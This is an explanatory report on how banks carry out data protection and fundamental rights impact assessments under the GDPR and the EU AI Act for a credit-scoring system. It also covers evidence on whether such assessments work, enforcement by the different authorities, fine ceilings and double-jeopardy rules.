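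The bank then chooses measures for each risk. It asks the firm to retrain the scorer so that reliable minority applicants count for more. A new test then gives error rates of 11% for the majority and 14% for the minority. At that rate, the bank would wrongly refuse about 210 minority applicants a year, 45 more than at the majority's rate. Anyone refused can get a full review by an employee within three days, which makes errors easier to correct. With a high probability, medium exposure, high gravity and low effort, the table gives a medium risk. The bank also restricts access to the scoring logs, tells refused applicants which changes would have altered the result, and lets only two administrators open the parameter file.

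The remaining gap may still be unlawful even if its risk is rated medium. Equality law may require the bank to justify the difference, for example by showing that no equally accurate scorer would treat the minority better. The bank should therefore record which alternatives it tried and how much accuracy each one lost. A risk table helps the bank decide which problems to tackle first, but somebody still has to check whether each remaining effect breaks the law.

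Someone with authority to cancel the project must then decide whether to go ahead. If the risk to equal treatment had stayed high, the bank would have had to redesign the process, drop the scorer, or consult the data protection authority before starting. With the ratings above, the bank can proceed. It sends the completed FRIA template to the market surveillance authority and keeps the DPIA for its own records.

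Both laws require the bank to update the file when something relevant changes. The bank might set its own triggers, such as a new version of the scorer, a new type of loan, a published attack on similar models, or a month in which employees reverse more than 20% of the refusals that applicants contest. It can keep a single change log for both laws, but it must record whether each change affects the DPIA, the FRIA or both.

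### Which finding meets which requirement

| Finding in the bank's file | DPIA, Article 35(7) GDPR | FRIA, Article 27(1) AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| How the scorer fits into the loan process | (a) Description | (a) Process |
| Daily use for three years | (a) Description | (b) Period and frequency |
| The 12-input version is almost as accurate | (b) Necessity | Not required |
| Legal basis and storage periods | (b) Necessity and proportionality | Not required |
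| Groups of applicants who may be treated differently | (c) Risks | (c) Affected groups |
| 30% against 10% wrongly refused | (c) Risks | (d) Risks of harm |
| Attack identifies 12 of 1,000 past borrowers | (c) Risks | (d) Possibly |
| Employee review within three days | (d) Measures | (e) Oversight |
| Complaints procedure and responsible manager | (d) In part | (f) Governance and complaints |
| Restricted logs and parameter file | (d) Measures | (f) In part |

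If the bank had completed only a DPIA, it would still need to add the period and frequency of use, unless it had already included them, and probably the arrangements for complaints and governance. If it had completed only a FRIA, it would still need to add the necessity test and the legal basis. The two assessments overlap most in their findings on risks, which also take the most work to produce.

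Much of the table also overlaps with the firm's risk management under Article 9. The firm needs the error rates and attack results for its own file, and it can sell the scorer more easily if it presents them in a form every bank can use. The bank should tell the firm what it learns from using the scorer, such as a high rate of successful complaints from one region, because the firm has to assess risks that appear after the sale.

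### Intellectual property in a separate part

A leak could also harm the software firm, whose parameter file the bank holds. Neither the DPIA nor the FRIA requires the bank to assess that risk, because the loss would fall on a company. The bank can still examine it at the same time, in a short separate part that records:

- each asset, its owner, and the contract or law that protects it;
- how it could leak, for example through theft of the file, copying through queries, or an explanation that gives away too much;
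- what tests have shown;
- the measures, and the person responsible for them.

Sharing the tests makes sense because the firm can use one set of queries to check whether an outsider can identify past borrowers or copy the scorer. Some measures, such as query limits and restricted access to the parameters, also help with both risks.

The bank should judge risks to people separately from risks to its business. A DPIA considers risks to people, and a company's lost profits must not make those risks look smaller. If the bank put both in one list, it might see a high chance that an explanation to Ben, the refused applicant, would help a competitor and a medium chance that he couldn't challenge an error, and conclude that it should tell him less. The Court of Justice has left it to the authority or the court to weigh these interests when a company claims secrecy, so the bank can't settle the matter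 in its own favour.

The two parts also have different readers. The bank sends the FRIA to the market surveillance authority, and might publish a summary of it or show it to a consumer group. The bank shouldn't include a description of how to copy the firm's scorer, and sharing one could breach the licence. The authority has to keep what it receives confidential, but the bank doesn't have to send a list of weaknesses that the authority didn't request.

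The one exception is a high-risk system that could reproduce authors' protected works, because that harm belongs in the FRIA. This exception doesn't apply to the bank, because its scorer outputs only a number.

### Objections to a combined assessment

Critics fear that a combined assessment will reduce very different rights to one score. The bank's ratings show how that could mislead. With low as 1 and very high as 4, the four ratings before measures are 3, 2, 2 and 1. Their average is 2, or medium, which hides the high risk to minority applicants. Adding two more rights that the scorer hardly affects, each rated 1, would lower the average to about 1.7 and make the scorer look safer.

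Mantelero's separate ratings avoid this, but the bank still has to make one decision about the scorer. It can base that decision on the highest remaining rating, so that good results for privacy can't offset bad ones for equal treatment. The ratings are still partly subjective. Another bank could reasonably call the exposure high instead of medium, because the scorer treats every member of the minority in the same way. The written reasons therefore matter more than the labels, because they include facts an authority can check, such as the figure of 450 wrongly refused people.

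Another objection is that when the same people do both assessments, the broader one narrows to data protection. According to Rijo, Mantelero acknowledges in his note that a DPIA should already cover other rights, but finds that in practice it gives them limited attention. Assessors tend to justify their conclusions in terms of data protection, which hides their reasoning about the other rights. The amended Article 27(4) could make this worse, because a deployer short of time will be tempted to fill the FRIA with passages from a DPIA that did not cover discrimination.

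Even the Catalan template shows the imbalance, since its index allots about forty pages to the DPIA and five to the FRIA. Page counts exaggerate the difference, because an organisation fills in the FRIA tables again for every right. But a bank that works through the template in order will answer dozens of questions about data before it reaches equal treatment. The bank can reduce this problem by listing the affected groups and rights before it starts either questionnaire, and by including someone who knows equality law and someone who handles loan complaints. The GDPR gives the data protection officer a role in the DPIA, but organisations do not have to put that officer in charge of the FRIA.

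The most serious objection is that companies assess themselves and want a favourable result. The Spanish consumer federation CECU (2025) says DPIAs are often minimal, unpublished and done without the participation of the people affected. It sees similar weaknesses in the risk assessments that large online platforms carry out under the EU's Digital Services Act, such as vague measurements and little civil society involvement. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to turn the FRIA into a checklist "inherently dangerous".

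CECU wants affected groups to take part from the outset, companies to publish the results, and authorities to have the resources to review them. It also wants an assessment to be able to stop a deployment. In CECU's comparison, existing assessment models meet these demands to different degrees. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method includes an option to stop, but its tools for involving people are still in development. The Dutch FRAIA brings several professions together and encourages reflection, but becomes superficial without a good facilitator. The Catalan model fits the AI Act well but has no specific guidance on public participation.

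The law requires much less than CECU asks for. Article 27 does not require deployers to publish the FRIA or consult anybody. Recital 96 encourages them to involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society, especially in the public sector, as the law firm Timelex explains in *Unlocking Ethical AI*. *Proposing PaFRIA* builds a participatory procedure on that recital, but a bank is free to ignore it. The GDPR goes slightly further, because the controller must seek the views of the people affected where appropriate, provided this does not harm commercial interests or security. A reluctant bank could use those conditions to justify not consulting them.

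Companies can reply that they know their own systems best and that an outside assessor would depend on their documents anyway. That is a good reason for the bank to do the assessment, but not for it to be the only judge. The compulsory notice to the market surveillance authority helps, because a bank that understates a risk leaves a signed record that an authority or a court may later compare with its internal figures. This deters understatement most when the findings are numerical. If the firm reported a 30% error rate and the bank's FRIA called the risk of discrimination negligible, the contradiction would be easy to prove.

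Participation can also improve the assessment with modest effort. The bank could show ten refused applicants its draft refusal letter and ask what they would do next. If seven of them didn't realise they could request a review, the measure the bank relied on to lower the consumer protection risk wouldn't be working, so its rating for that risk would be wrong.

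## How well do these assessments work in practice?

An impact assessment is worthwhile if it leads an organisation to improve a system or drop a harmful one. The evidence on how often that happens is indirect and comes from one regulator's records, a survey, a set of interviews, a study of compliance tools and a few small trials. Few deployers have carried out a FRIA, because the duty starts in December 2027. DPIAs have been compulsory since 2018, but companies seldom publish them, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from regulators.

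### The Irish regulator's review

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), or DPC, is the lead GDPR authority for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In September 2026 the DPC published a review of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025. In those years it dealt with companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok over about 180 AI products and services, and its staff read thousands of pages of risk assessments and other documents. According to the DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), this supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. It aims to influence a product's design before launch.

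Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounts for 25% of all the Irish Data Protection Commission's contacts with controllers, and that generative AI makes up 79% of that share.

Most of the AI engagements ended in recommendations. The main subjects were transparency and the use of legitimate interests as a legal basis for training. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of the supervision decisions involved transparency. The DPC criticised notices that were hard to find, did not address users, or were attached to features people don't use. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, for example that fraudsters who knew about a detection system might evade it. The DPC replied that informing people afterwards never makes up for failing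 to inform them before the processing starts. A bank that mentioned its credit scorer only in a general privacy policy, and not on the loan application form, would risk the same criticism.

The DPC reports significant improvements in legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. In the cases with public details, the amount of change varied:

- Etsy: the DPC had concerns about transparency and retention periods in the online marketplace's chatbot. According to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, Etsy added a link to its help centre and stated the retention periods in its privacy policy. Users got better information, but neither change affects how the chatbot handles their data.
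- Meta and LinkedIn: the DPC required both companies to improve transparency, minimise the data they use to train generative models and protect under-18s. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* adds that the regulator had still not found either company's processing compliant.
- Private messages: several companies planned to train models on data that AI agents had extracted from users' private messages. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, announced that these companies had committed not to do so.

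The last case is the best evidence of a real change because it affects what goes into the models, though the DPC still has to check that the companies keep their word. It is weak evidence for self-assessment, because any assessments the companies did themselves had not stopped the plans, which changed only after the regulator objected.

A favourable DPIA also doesn't prove that the processing is safe. According to *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026), the football club FC Barcelona rated 14 of the 17 risks in its DPIA as low and was still fined under Article 35 of the GDPR. One case can't show how common such assessments are, since regulators fine organisations for bad assessments and say little about the rest.

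The Irish review also has limits. The DPC is judging its own work and has no comparable group of products it did not supervise. The companies in the review are also much larger than most lenders, and their lawyers expect a regulator to read what they write.

### What practitioners and developers report

In *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build machine-learning products about the work that the paperwork is meant to document. They sent an online questionnaire to contacts in more than 50 organisations, asked them to pass it on, and posted it in professional networks. In November 2024, 250 people began the survey and 185 from 24 EU countries completed it. The questions did not mention legal duties, so that respondents would not feel they were admitting to a breach.

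When asked about the problems they face, 43% of respondents chose missing values, 41% a lack of documentation, 37% data privacy, 33% incorrect values and 30% bias. The lack of documentation matters most for impact assessments. If the software firm's engineers never recorded where the borrowers' records came from, somebody has to reconstruct that history when the bank asks for it. Wang and colleagues warn that documentation reconstructed this way is expensive and often incomplete.

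Respondents' main reason for fixing data problems was the model's performance, which 68% chose. For the credit scorer, that motive would help with errors that lower overall accuracy, but less with an error that affects only a few hundred young applicants and hardly changes the average.

Respondents who worked with their company's legal team knew of 3.8 aspects of personal data protection on average, compared with 1.9 for the others, and felt responsible for 2.4, compared with 1.3. Working with lawyers may well teach engineers about the law, but the difference could also arise because heavily regulated and larger companies tend to have both more lawyers and better-informed engineers. Half of the respondents whose teams handle personal data knew about privacy-enhancing technologies, but only 41% of those who knew felt responsible for using them.

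Respondents who reported working on fair representation in their data were also more likely to report bias as an unsolved problem (a correlation of 0.58). Those who reported using privacy technologies were likewise more likely to report privacy problems (0.53). Wang and colleagues do not conclude that the measures fail, since teams probably adopt them where the problems are worst or most visible. Comparing companies that carry out thorough assessments with those that don't raises the same difficulty, because the thorough ones may have riskier systems.

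The sample has weaknesses because contacts recruited other contacts and almost 30% of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The survey also did not cover DPIAs, so it describes the conditions in which people write assessments, not the quality of those assessments.

*We are not Future-ready* describes how developers think about privacy risks in general-purpose AI. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 developers from 12 European countries between June and August 2024, for 53 minutes on average. They asked each developer to rank five categories of privacy risk by urgency and to discuss 18 protective measures.

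The developers did not agree on the ranking, for reasons that included recent scandals, their ethical views, and whether they had consumers or businesses in mind. Two competent teams could therefore assess the same system and set different priorities. Most developers knew the available measures, but few used more than a small number of them, such as anonymisation. Some said unclear regulation left them unprepared.

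The researchers interviewed only 25 people. They recruited 17 through LinkedIn, where they approached more than 150, and the other eight were personal contacts or referrals. The participants also saw the questions in advance. But people who want to make a good impression would normally exaggerate their use of protective measures, so actual use in this group is probably no higher than reported. The finding may be out of date, since the interviews took place around the time the AI Act entered into force.

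### Can a compliance checker help?

A small company without a lawyer may turn to an online checker, which asks questions about an AI system and reports the duties that apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 such tools and selected 12 using criteria such as public access and popularity. Eight of the 12 are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as model documentation. The European Commission runs one of the questionnaires.

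The researchers wrote six test cases: emotion recognition at work, which is prohibited; the screening of CVs, which is high-risk; an online shop's chatbot; a general-purpose model; a spam filter; and a model used only for research. They entered each case into the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. They also checked which of 18 articles of the AI Act each of the 12 tools covers:

| Subject | Article | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
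|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 5 | 10 |
| High-risk classification | 6 | 10 |
| Transparency duties | 50 | 9 |
| Risk management | 9 | 5 |
| Data governance | 10 | 5 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | 4 |
| Deployers' duties | 26 | 5 |
| FRIA | 27 | 3 |

Most of the tools can identify a bank's credit scorer as high-risk, but only three also identify the need for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and the Commission's own checker is not among them. Only four of the eight questionnaires identified the user's role under the Act, so a bank could receive a list of the software firm's duties instead of its own.

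Tao and colleagues did not establish the correct legal answer for every case, so they give no accuracy rate. They also give no rate of agreement between the tools, but they do document several errors. One questionnaire classed any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns its use by law enforcement in public places; another tool asked the question correctly. A chatbot classed the same system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o and, correctly, as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot wrongly classed a system as prohibited and corrected itself only after the user objected. A user who wants a lighter classification could object to a correct answer too. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent.

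The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13% to 23% in collections of scientific text, though legal advice naturally needs more caution. Of the 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", only 52 gave the user a step to take, and 135 restated a legal duty.

Some of these tools claim only to classify systems, and that is mostly what they do. A small firm could mistake the result for proof of compliance. The study tested the tools against the original AI Act, so it can't show which of them reflect the July 2026 changes.

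### The Catalan trials

Mantelero's FRIA method has been through trials on real projects. The Catalan Data Protection Authority, APDCAT, presented the first four in January 2025:

- Education: evaluating learning outcomes and predicting which students will drop out.
- Personnel: supporting decisions in human resources management.
- Healthcare: cancer treatment that relies on medical images.
- Social services: a voice assistant for elderly people.

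The Catalan Data Protection Authority later reported a fifth case and invited organisations to submit more.

In each trial, the organisation rated the risks before and after choosing its measures. APDCAT argues that this comparison is the only way to show that an organisation has dealt with a risk specifically and effectively. But a lower second rating is based on what the assessors expect the measures to achieve. If a university rates the risk of unfair dropout predictions as high, adds a review by a tutor and then rates the risk as medium, it still has to find out whether tutors ever overrule the system.

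The participants judged the results themselves. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and its use cases, and was written by people from participating bodies, including two universities, a city council and CaixaBank. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT)'s *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) says the cases showed effective risk analysis and management, but it gives no measurements of the systems before and after. It also reports that the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have adopted the model. These adoptions are good evidence that organisations find the method usable, which matters because Mantelero told APDCAT that the hardest part was keeping it simple.

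Politecnico di Torino, Mantelero's university, objects that some rival methods have never been tried on concrete cases or "lack detailed evidence of their performance". The Catalan model has been tried on concrete cases, but it does not yet have detailed evidence of its performance from outsiders. The trial closest to the credit scorer has the same limitation. In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues (2025) apply their own method, which combines a questionnaire with a risk matrix, to LoanLens, a loan system.

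APDCAT found in the trials that assessments need people from inside the organisation with different expertise, including AI, fundamental rights and risk management. This agrees with the survey's finding about engineers who work with lawyers, although neither source measured whether mixed teams produce fairer systems.

### Better systems or better paperwork?

The evidence shows that organisations can complete these assessments, but that many lack the records to do them well. Systems sometimes change when a regulator reads the documents before launch, but the evidence does not show that an assessment improves a system when nobody outside the organisation checks it.

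The published cases may make internal assessments look less useful than they are. Fines and regulators' objections become public, but a bank has no reason to announce that its own DPIA led it to drop an unfair scoring model.

A randomised trial could settle much of this, and the postponed deadline makes one possible. Until December 2027, a bank may lawfully introduce a credit scorer without a FRIA, so researchers could decide by lot which banks do one. The trial could run as follows:

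1. Each bank completes its DPIA, which the GDPR requires anyway, and deposits a copy of its planned scorer, pass mark, refusal letter and review procedure with the researchers.
2. The researchers assign half of the banks at random to carry out a FRIA before launch. The others do theirs after the trial.
3. Six months later, outside testers compare each bank's current system with the deposited one, without knowing which banks did a FRIA. They run both versions on the same old loans and measure the gap in wrongful refusals between women and men and between age groups. They also test for leakage and ask refused applicants whether they understood the letter.
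4. Lawyers, who also don't know the groups, rate the banks' documents.

The group of banks that did no FRIA is essential because banks also improve their systems for other reasons. Suppose the gap in wrongful refusals falls from 12 to 5 percentage points in banks that did a FRIA and from 12 to 9 in the others. The FRIA would account for about four points of the seven-point drop. If the documents improved but the gap fell equally in both groups, the FRIA would have improved only the paperwork.

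The number of banks needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest effect worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the change across banks. The other two numbers correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With δ at 4 points and σ at 6, each group needs about 36 banks, or 72 in all. Five trials are too few to reliably distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

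Banks that volunteer may be more conscientious than average, and all of them would know they were being observed, so the result might not hold for a reluctant lender that copies its FRIA from a template. After December 2027, researchers could no longer leave out the FRIA, but they could still randomly assign additions to it, such as an outside reviewer or a meeting with refused applicants. This would test the changes that critics of self-assessment want.

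## Who enforces the two laws, and what happens when they conflict?

Once the high-risk rules apply, at least two authorities will supervise the bank's credit scorer. The data protection authority checks how the bank uses applicants' data, the bank's financial supervisor will check how the bank uses the scorer under the AI Act, and neither can overrule the other.

### The authorities

Every member state has at least one independent data protection authority, which can investigate, issue fines, and ban processing under the GDPR. If a company's processing affects people in several countries, the authority where it has its main establishment takes the lead. Suppose the software firm has its headquarters in Ireland and trains a model on records of French and Polish borrowers. Ireland's authority would investigate and draft a decision, the French and Polish authorities could object, and the EDPB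 would settle any remaining dispute.

Under the AI Act, each country's market surveillance authority enforces the rules in its own market, and there is no lead authority. When one authority restricts a system, it notifies the others, which must take similar measures if nobody objects within three months. The Commission decides disputes.

The European Commission's *Article 74* page gives the amended rules on who supervises what:

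| What the authority supervises | Authority | Law |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's use of applicants' data | Data protection authority | GDPR |
| The bank's use of the credit scorer | Financial supervisor, unless the member state chooses another authority | AI Act |
| High-risk systems for police, migration, justice and elections | Data protection authority, or another with the same guarantees of independence | AI Act |
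| High-risk systems of EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor | AI Act |
| General-purpose models | The Commission, through its AI Office | AI Act |

The third row comes from Article 74(8), which also covers biometric systems in those fields. In a country that picks its data protection authority for this role, one body can check a police system under both laws. The bank's fundamental rights impact assessment, by contrast, will go to a supervisor whose main job is keeping banks sound. Article 74 is somewhat unclear about whether that supervisor also checks the software firm, which is not a financial institution.

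### What the 2026 amendments changed

The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if one company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The European Union's amending regulation made this power exclusive and extended it to companies in the same group. It also added AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT falls into this last category because the Commission designated it in August 2026, according to Adnkronos' *ChatGPT, Reddit e Roblox nel mirino dell'antitrust UE* (2026).

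National authorities still supervise some systems, including those that financial institutions provide. The AI Office has no authority over a deployer outside the provider's group. If OpenAI sold a credit-scoring system built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, the financial supervisor would supervise the bank that used the system, and the data protection authorities would supervise both companies' use of personal data.

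For these systems, new Articles 75a to 75d let the AI Office demand information, inspect and seal business premises, and order a company to explain its system and keep data and documents. The Office can make a company's promises binding and fine it for breaking them. To force compliance, it can impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or €10 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €73 billion. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

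The AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that draft procedural rules from October would restart that period after any of six investigative steps, up to a limit of ten years.

Article 77 concerns bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. The original Act let them request documentation about high-risk systems directly, as long as they informed the market surveillance authority. Now they request it from that authority, which must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. If Ben, who was refused a loan, complained of discrimination, an equality body could ask the financial supervisor for the bank's impact assessment and the firm's test results. The equality body no longer has to find out who holds which document, but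 it depends on a supervisor whose only deadline is "without undue delay". The equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to question the bank directly.

### How large the fines can be

Article 99 of the AI Act sets its maximum fines, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* reproduces that article as amended. Article 83 of the GDPR sets the maximum fines under that law. Each maximum is a fixed amount or a percentage of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the AI Act uses whichever is lower, but the GDPR has no such rule. The table compares the maximum fines for a bank with a turnover of €2 billion and a small software firm with a turnover of €20 million.

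| Infringement | Ceiling | Bank | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: principles, legal basis, people's rights | €20m or 4% | €80m | €20m |
| GDPR: security, records, impact assessment | €10m or 2% | €40m | €10m |
| AI Act: prohibited practices | €35m or 7% | €140m | €1.4m |
| AI Act: most duties of providers and deployers | €15m or 3% | €60m | €0.6m |
| AI Act: misleading information to authorities | €7.5m or 1% | €20m | €0.2m |

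For the bank, the main ceilings are therefore €80 million under the GDPR and €60 million under the AI Act. The firm's GDPR ceiling equals its whole annual turnover and is 33 times its AI Act ceiling. A fine of its whole turnover would be disproportionate for an ordinary infringement, but the gap shows that small developers risk much smaller fines under the AI Act than under the GDPR.

The 3% ceiling applies to breaches of Article 26, on deployers' duties, but not Article 27, which requires the fundamental rights impact assessment. A bank that skips that assessment therefore faces whatever penalty its member state has chosen, which may differ between countries. If it skips its data protection impact assessment, the ceiling is €40 million everywhere.

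Until December 2027, only the GDPR's fines matter for the scorer.

### Can two authorities fine the same leak?

If an attacker queries the firm's scorer in 2028 and works out whose records it was trained on, the data protection authority could fine the firm for poor security, and the market surveillance authority could fine it for a product that is too vulnerable to attack. Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars a second criminal trial or punishment for an offence after a final acquittal or conviction. Administrative fines can count as criminal depending on their nature and severity, and large fines under either law likely would.

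The Court of Justice set out how this works in a case about bpost, Belgium's postal operator. The postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million in July 2011 because its rebates discriminated between customers. In December 2012 the competition authority fined it €37.4 million for abusing its market power with the same rebates. A Brussels court later annulled the first fine because the rebates were not discriminatory, and bpost argued that this acquittal barred the second fine.

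In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *bpost* (2022), the judges held that the bar applies if the first decision is final, rests on the merits, and concerns the same facts as the second case. The facts are the same if they involve the same offender and are inextricably linked in time and space. Similar facts are not enough, and it makes no difference that the two laws protect different interests. Those interests matter only afterwards, when a court decides whether a second penalty is justified. It can be, on these conditions:

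- The law provides for both proceedings, under different legislation with different objectives.
- Clear and precise rules let the company predict which conduct may lead to both, and that the authorities will coordinate.
- The authorities do coordinate, and act close together in time. The 17 months between the two Belgian decisions seemed close enough.
- The penalties together match the seriousness of the conduct.

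In the scorer's case, whether anyone is punished twice for the same thing depends largely on whom each authority fines and for what. If the data protection authority fines the bank for careless access controls and the market surveillance authority fines the firm for a weak design, neither is punished twice. The same is true if the firm receives one fine for training without a legal basis and another for poor security, because the fines concern different facts.

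If both authorities fine the firm for the same weakness, they must meet the conditions for imposing both fines. Article 99 of the AI Act requires authorities to take account of fines under other laws for the same conduct, so a firm can foresee both. If the appropriate total is €400,000 and the data protection authority has already imposed €300,000, the second fine should be about €100,000. Article 74 also obliges member states to facilitate coordination. The rules are less specific when the AI Act fine comes first, because the GDPR mentions only other mitigating factors in general.

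The firm's best argument is that the two laws' aims overlap, because the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including data protection. Postal rules and competition law, by contrast, have clearly different aims. Van Cleynenbreugel (2022), in *BPost and Nordzucker*, reads the judgments as ruling out any second proceeding with the same objective, however well the authorities coordinate. A court would probably still accept that the aims of the AI Act and data protection law differ, because the AI Act's security rule also covers attacks that expose nobody's data. The court would be harder to convince if the leak of borrowers' data were the only harm.

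A separate problem arises when authorities in two countries pursue the same company. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on both judgments, *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022), describes the sugar case *Nordzucker*. Germany's competition authority had fined the producer Südzucker €195.5 million for a cartel, and its decision mentioned a telephone call about the Austrian market. Austria's authority then relied on the same call. The Court allowed the Austrian case unless the German decision was already based on a finding about the cartel's object or effects in Austria.

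By the same reasoning, if the firm sells its weakly protected scorer in both countries, Germany's market surveillance authority can fine it for the German market and Austria's for the Austrian one. If the German fine already covers Austrian customers, the Austrian fine is unlawful even if the conditions from *bpost* are met, because both authorities enforce the same law for the same purpose. Van Cleynenbreugel notes that the judgment gives authorities a reason to limit their decisions to their own territory so that others can still act. The problem is smaller under the GDPR, where the lead authority's decision can cover all the countries concerned.

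### A conforming scorer that the bank may not use

For credit scorers, the firm carries out the AI Act's conformity assessment itself. Suppose it does this properly in 2028 and sells the scorer to the bank, but a data protection authority then bans the bank from using it. The ban stands because the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. The bank must stop using the scorer at once, even if its financial supervisor is satisfied with it, or risk a fine of up to €80 million. The bank can challenge the ban in a national court, which can refer questions to the Court of Justice.

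The next step depends on the reason for the ban. If the bank refused people automatically and no exception allowed it, the bank is at fault. It can introduce a real human review, show the authority the new process and resume scoring. The firm's conformity assessment remains valid, and other banks can keep using the scorer.

If the firm trained the scorer unlawfully and the model still contains borrowers' data, every bank that uses it has the same problem, and the firm's declaration that the scorer complies with data protection law is wrong. Under Article 83 of the AI Act, the market surveillance authority can require the firm to correct a faulty declaration and can take the scorer off the market if it doesn't. Since the firm can't truthfully declare compliance, it has to retrain the model on lawful data or withdraw it. A finding under the GDPR can therefore lead to a product withdrawal under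 the AI Act, but each authority has to act separately.

Article 82 of the AI Act covers systems that meet all the Act's requirements but still endanger fundamental rights. It lets the market surveillance authority demand measures against that risk after consulting the bodies that protect those rights. A data protection authority that has banned one bank's processing could therefore ask the market surveillance authority to examine the scorer wherever it is used in the country.

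### Logs that one authority wants kept and another wants deleted

Young applicants complain that the bank's credit-scoring model treats them unfairly, and the financial supervisor tells the bank to keep all its scoring logs until the investigation ends, which may take two years. Meanwhile, the data protection authority finds that the logs contain applicants' full income and debts for no good reason, and orders the bank to delete them.

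The bank should first ask each authority exactly which data its order covers. If the supervisor needs only the score, the model version, the outcome and the applicant's age group, the bank can satisfy both orders by keeping those and deleting the rest.

The conflict is real if the supervisor also needs the incomes and debts to rerun the scorer. However, the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply to data that somebody must keep to meet a legal obligation. The data protection authority can also order restriction instead of erasure, so that the bank keeps the logs but uses them only for the investigation. This is usually best for the applicants too, since the logs may be their only proof of discrimination.

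If the data protection authority still insists on deletion, the bank can't rely on the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, because data protection law overrides it. The bank should ask a court to suspend the deletion order before the deadline, since deleted logs can't be restored and keeping them locked away for a few more months does little harm. If the court refuses, the bank must delete them, and it could then tell the supervisor that a binding order required the deletion.

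A retention order from the AI Office would be harder to resist, though the Office's power to issue one does not cover the bank's scorer. The amended Act expressly lets the Office make an operator keep all data the Office deems necessary for checking compliance, which gives the operator a clear legal obligation under the GDPR.

The two national authorities have no common superior to settle their disagreements. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a competition authority examining GDPR compliance must consult the data protection authorities and may not depart from their decisions. A court would probably expect similar cooperation from a financial supervisor, and the planned joint guidelines on the two laws may describe that cooperation.

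Data protection authorities have asked for a legal basis to share information with other regulators. Without one, an official who passes on a company's confidential documents may breach professional secrecy, and the company may get the evidence excluded. Article 77 now meets part of this request by requiring market surveillance authorities and fundamental-rights bodies to exchange information where necessary, but it does not cover exchanges between a data protection authority and, for example, a consumer authority. Information that the AI Office collects under Article 75a may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it is unclear whether a data protection authority that received it could base a GDPR fine on it.

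### Enforcement in late 2026

The actions against AI companies so far rest on different laws, and none has yet produced a large fine that survived in court.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is acting under the GDPR. In its statement of 4 December, it explains that it objected to companies' plans, since abandoned, to train models on private messages that AI agents can read, because it considers this training incompatible with the GDPR. People who write to someone with such an agent probably don't know that it exists, so they cannot object. Several companies have also promised not to train on special-category data, and talks on this and other issues continue. No fine or formal decision backs these commitments. If a company broke its word, the regulator would have to prove a breach of the GDPR, whereas the AI Office can fine a company simply for breaking a commitment that the Office has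 made binding.

Italy's case against OpenAI was also brought under the GDPR. In December 2024 the Italian authority announced a €15 million fine because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed them, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024). The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court decided the case on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. OpenAI had opened its European headquarters in Ireland during the Italian investigation, which made the Irish regulator its lead authority.

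The judgment would therefore not stop the Irish regulator from pursuing the same conduct, because under *bpost* only a decision on the merits bars a second case. But it leaves little case law on training. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) called the annulled decision the only final GDPR action of its kind in Europe. The Italian authority has since fined the operator of the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, partly because it prepared its data protection impact assessment late, the news agency Radiocor reported in July.

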